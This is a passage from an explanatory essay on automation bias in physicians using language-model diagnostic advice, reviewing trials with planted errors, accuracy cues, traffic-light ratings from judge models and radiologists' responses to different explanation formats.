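Training alone does not seem to be enough to prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without question. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of this bias. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians in the trial had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's suggestions, which about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions with clinically significant mistakes that the researchers had inserted. The second group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower.

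Warnings may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians who had also had AI training. Each physician assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues:

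- ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so that physicians would know roughly how often to expect mistakes.
- An accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues affected scores only on the three cases with errors, the gain there would be about 15 points.

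The traffic light is in effect a panel of whole-answer judges, so this trial is the most direct evidence that showing a checker's verdict can improve physicians' reasoning. But the confidence interval includes a very small benefit, and because the physicians saw both cues together, we can't tell which one helped. The abstract gives a single score for all six cases, so the cues may have worked partly by reassuring physicians about the good recommendations.

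The trial's conditions also favoured the warnings, because half the recommendations were wrong. The checker in the earlier example on rare errors had a precision of 28% when 2% of claims were false. Its precision would be 95% if half the claims were false, as in this trial.

The form of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which radiologists diagnosed real cases from scans. According to *Medizinische Diagnosen*, LMU München's press release on the study, the researchers randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three saw a language model's diagnosis alone, a list of possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation that covered image features, clinical clues and reasons for ruling out alternatives.

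Radiologists with the step-by-step explanation were the most accurate, at 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI. Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that a list can seem complete, so doctors think less about diagnoses that aren't on it.

This may seem to conflict with Chanda and colleagues' finding that supporting evidence can mislead. The difference may be that the radiologists had the scan in front of them and could see for themselves if the model described a feature that wasn't there. The dermatology physicians had only a written question and passages that CORA had chosen, and were told not to consult other sources. If this explanation is right, a flag should direct the doctor to evidence that the checker did not select, such as the full page of the guideline or the patient. For drug X, the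 full page might also include the line about pancreatitis, which a quotation of the kidney limit would leave out.

Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would test part of this. It would pair correct and incorrect answers with passages that support them, contradict them or are merely on the same topic, and would show some answers with no passage. A trial of a hallucination checker could similarly include correct flags, false alarms and unflagged errors, with an error rate close to that of real use. It would measure the share of errors that doctors correct once they see a flag. A hospital needs that number to apply the cost rule, and nobody has yet measured it well.
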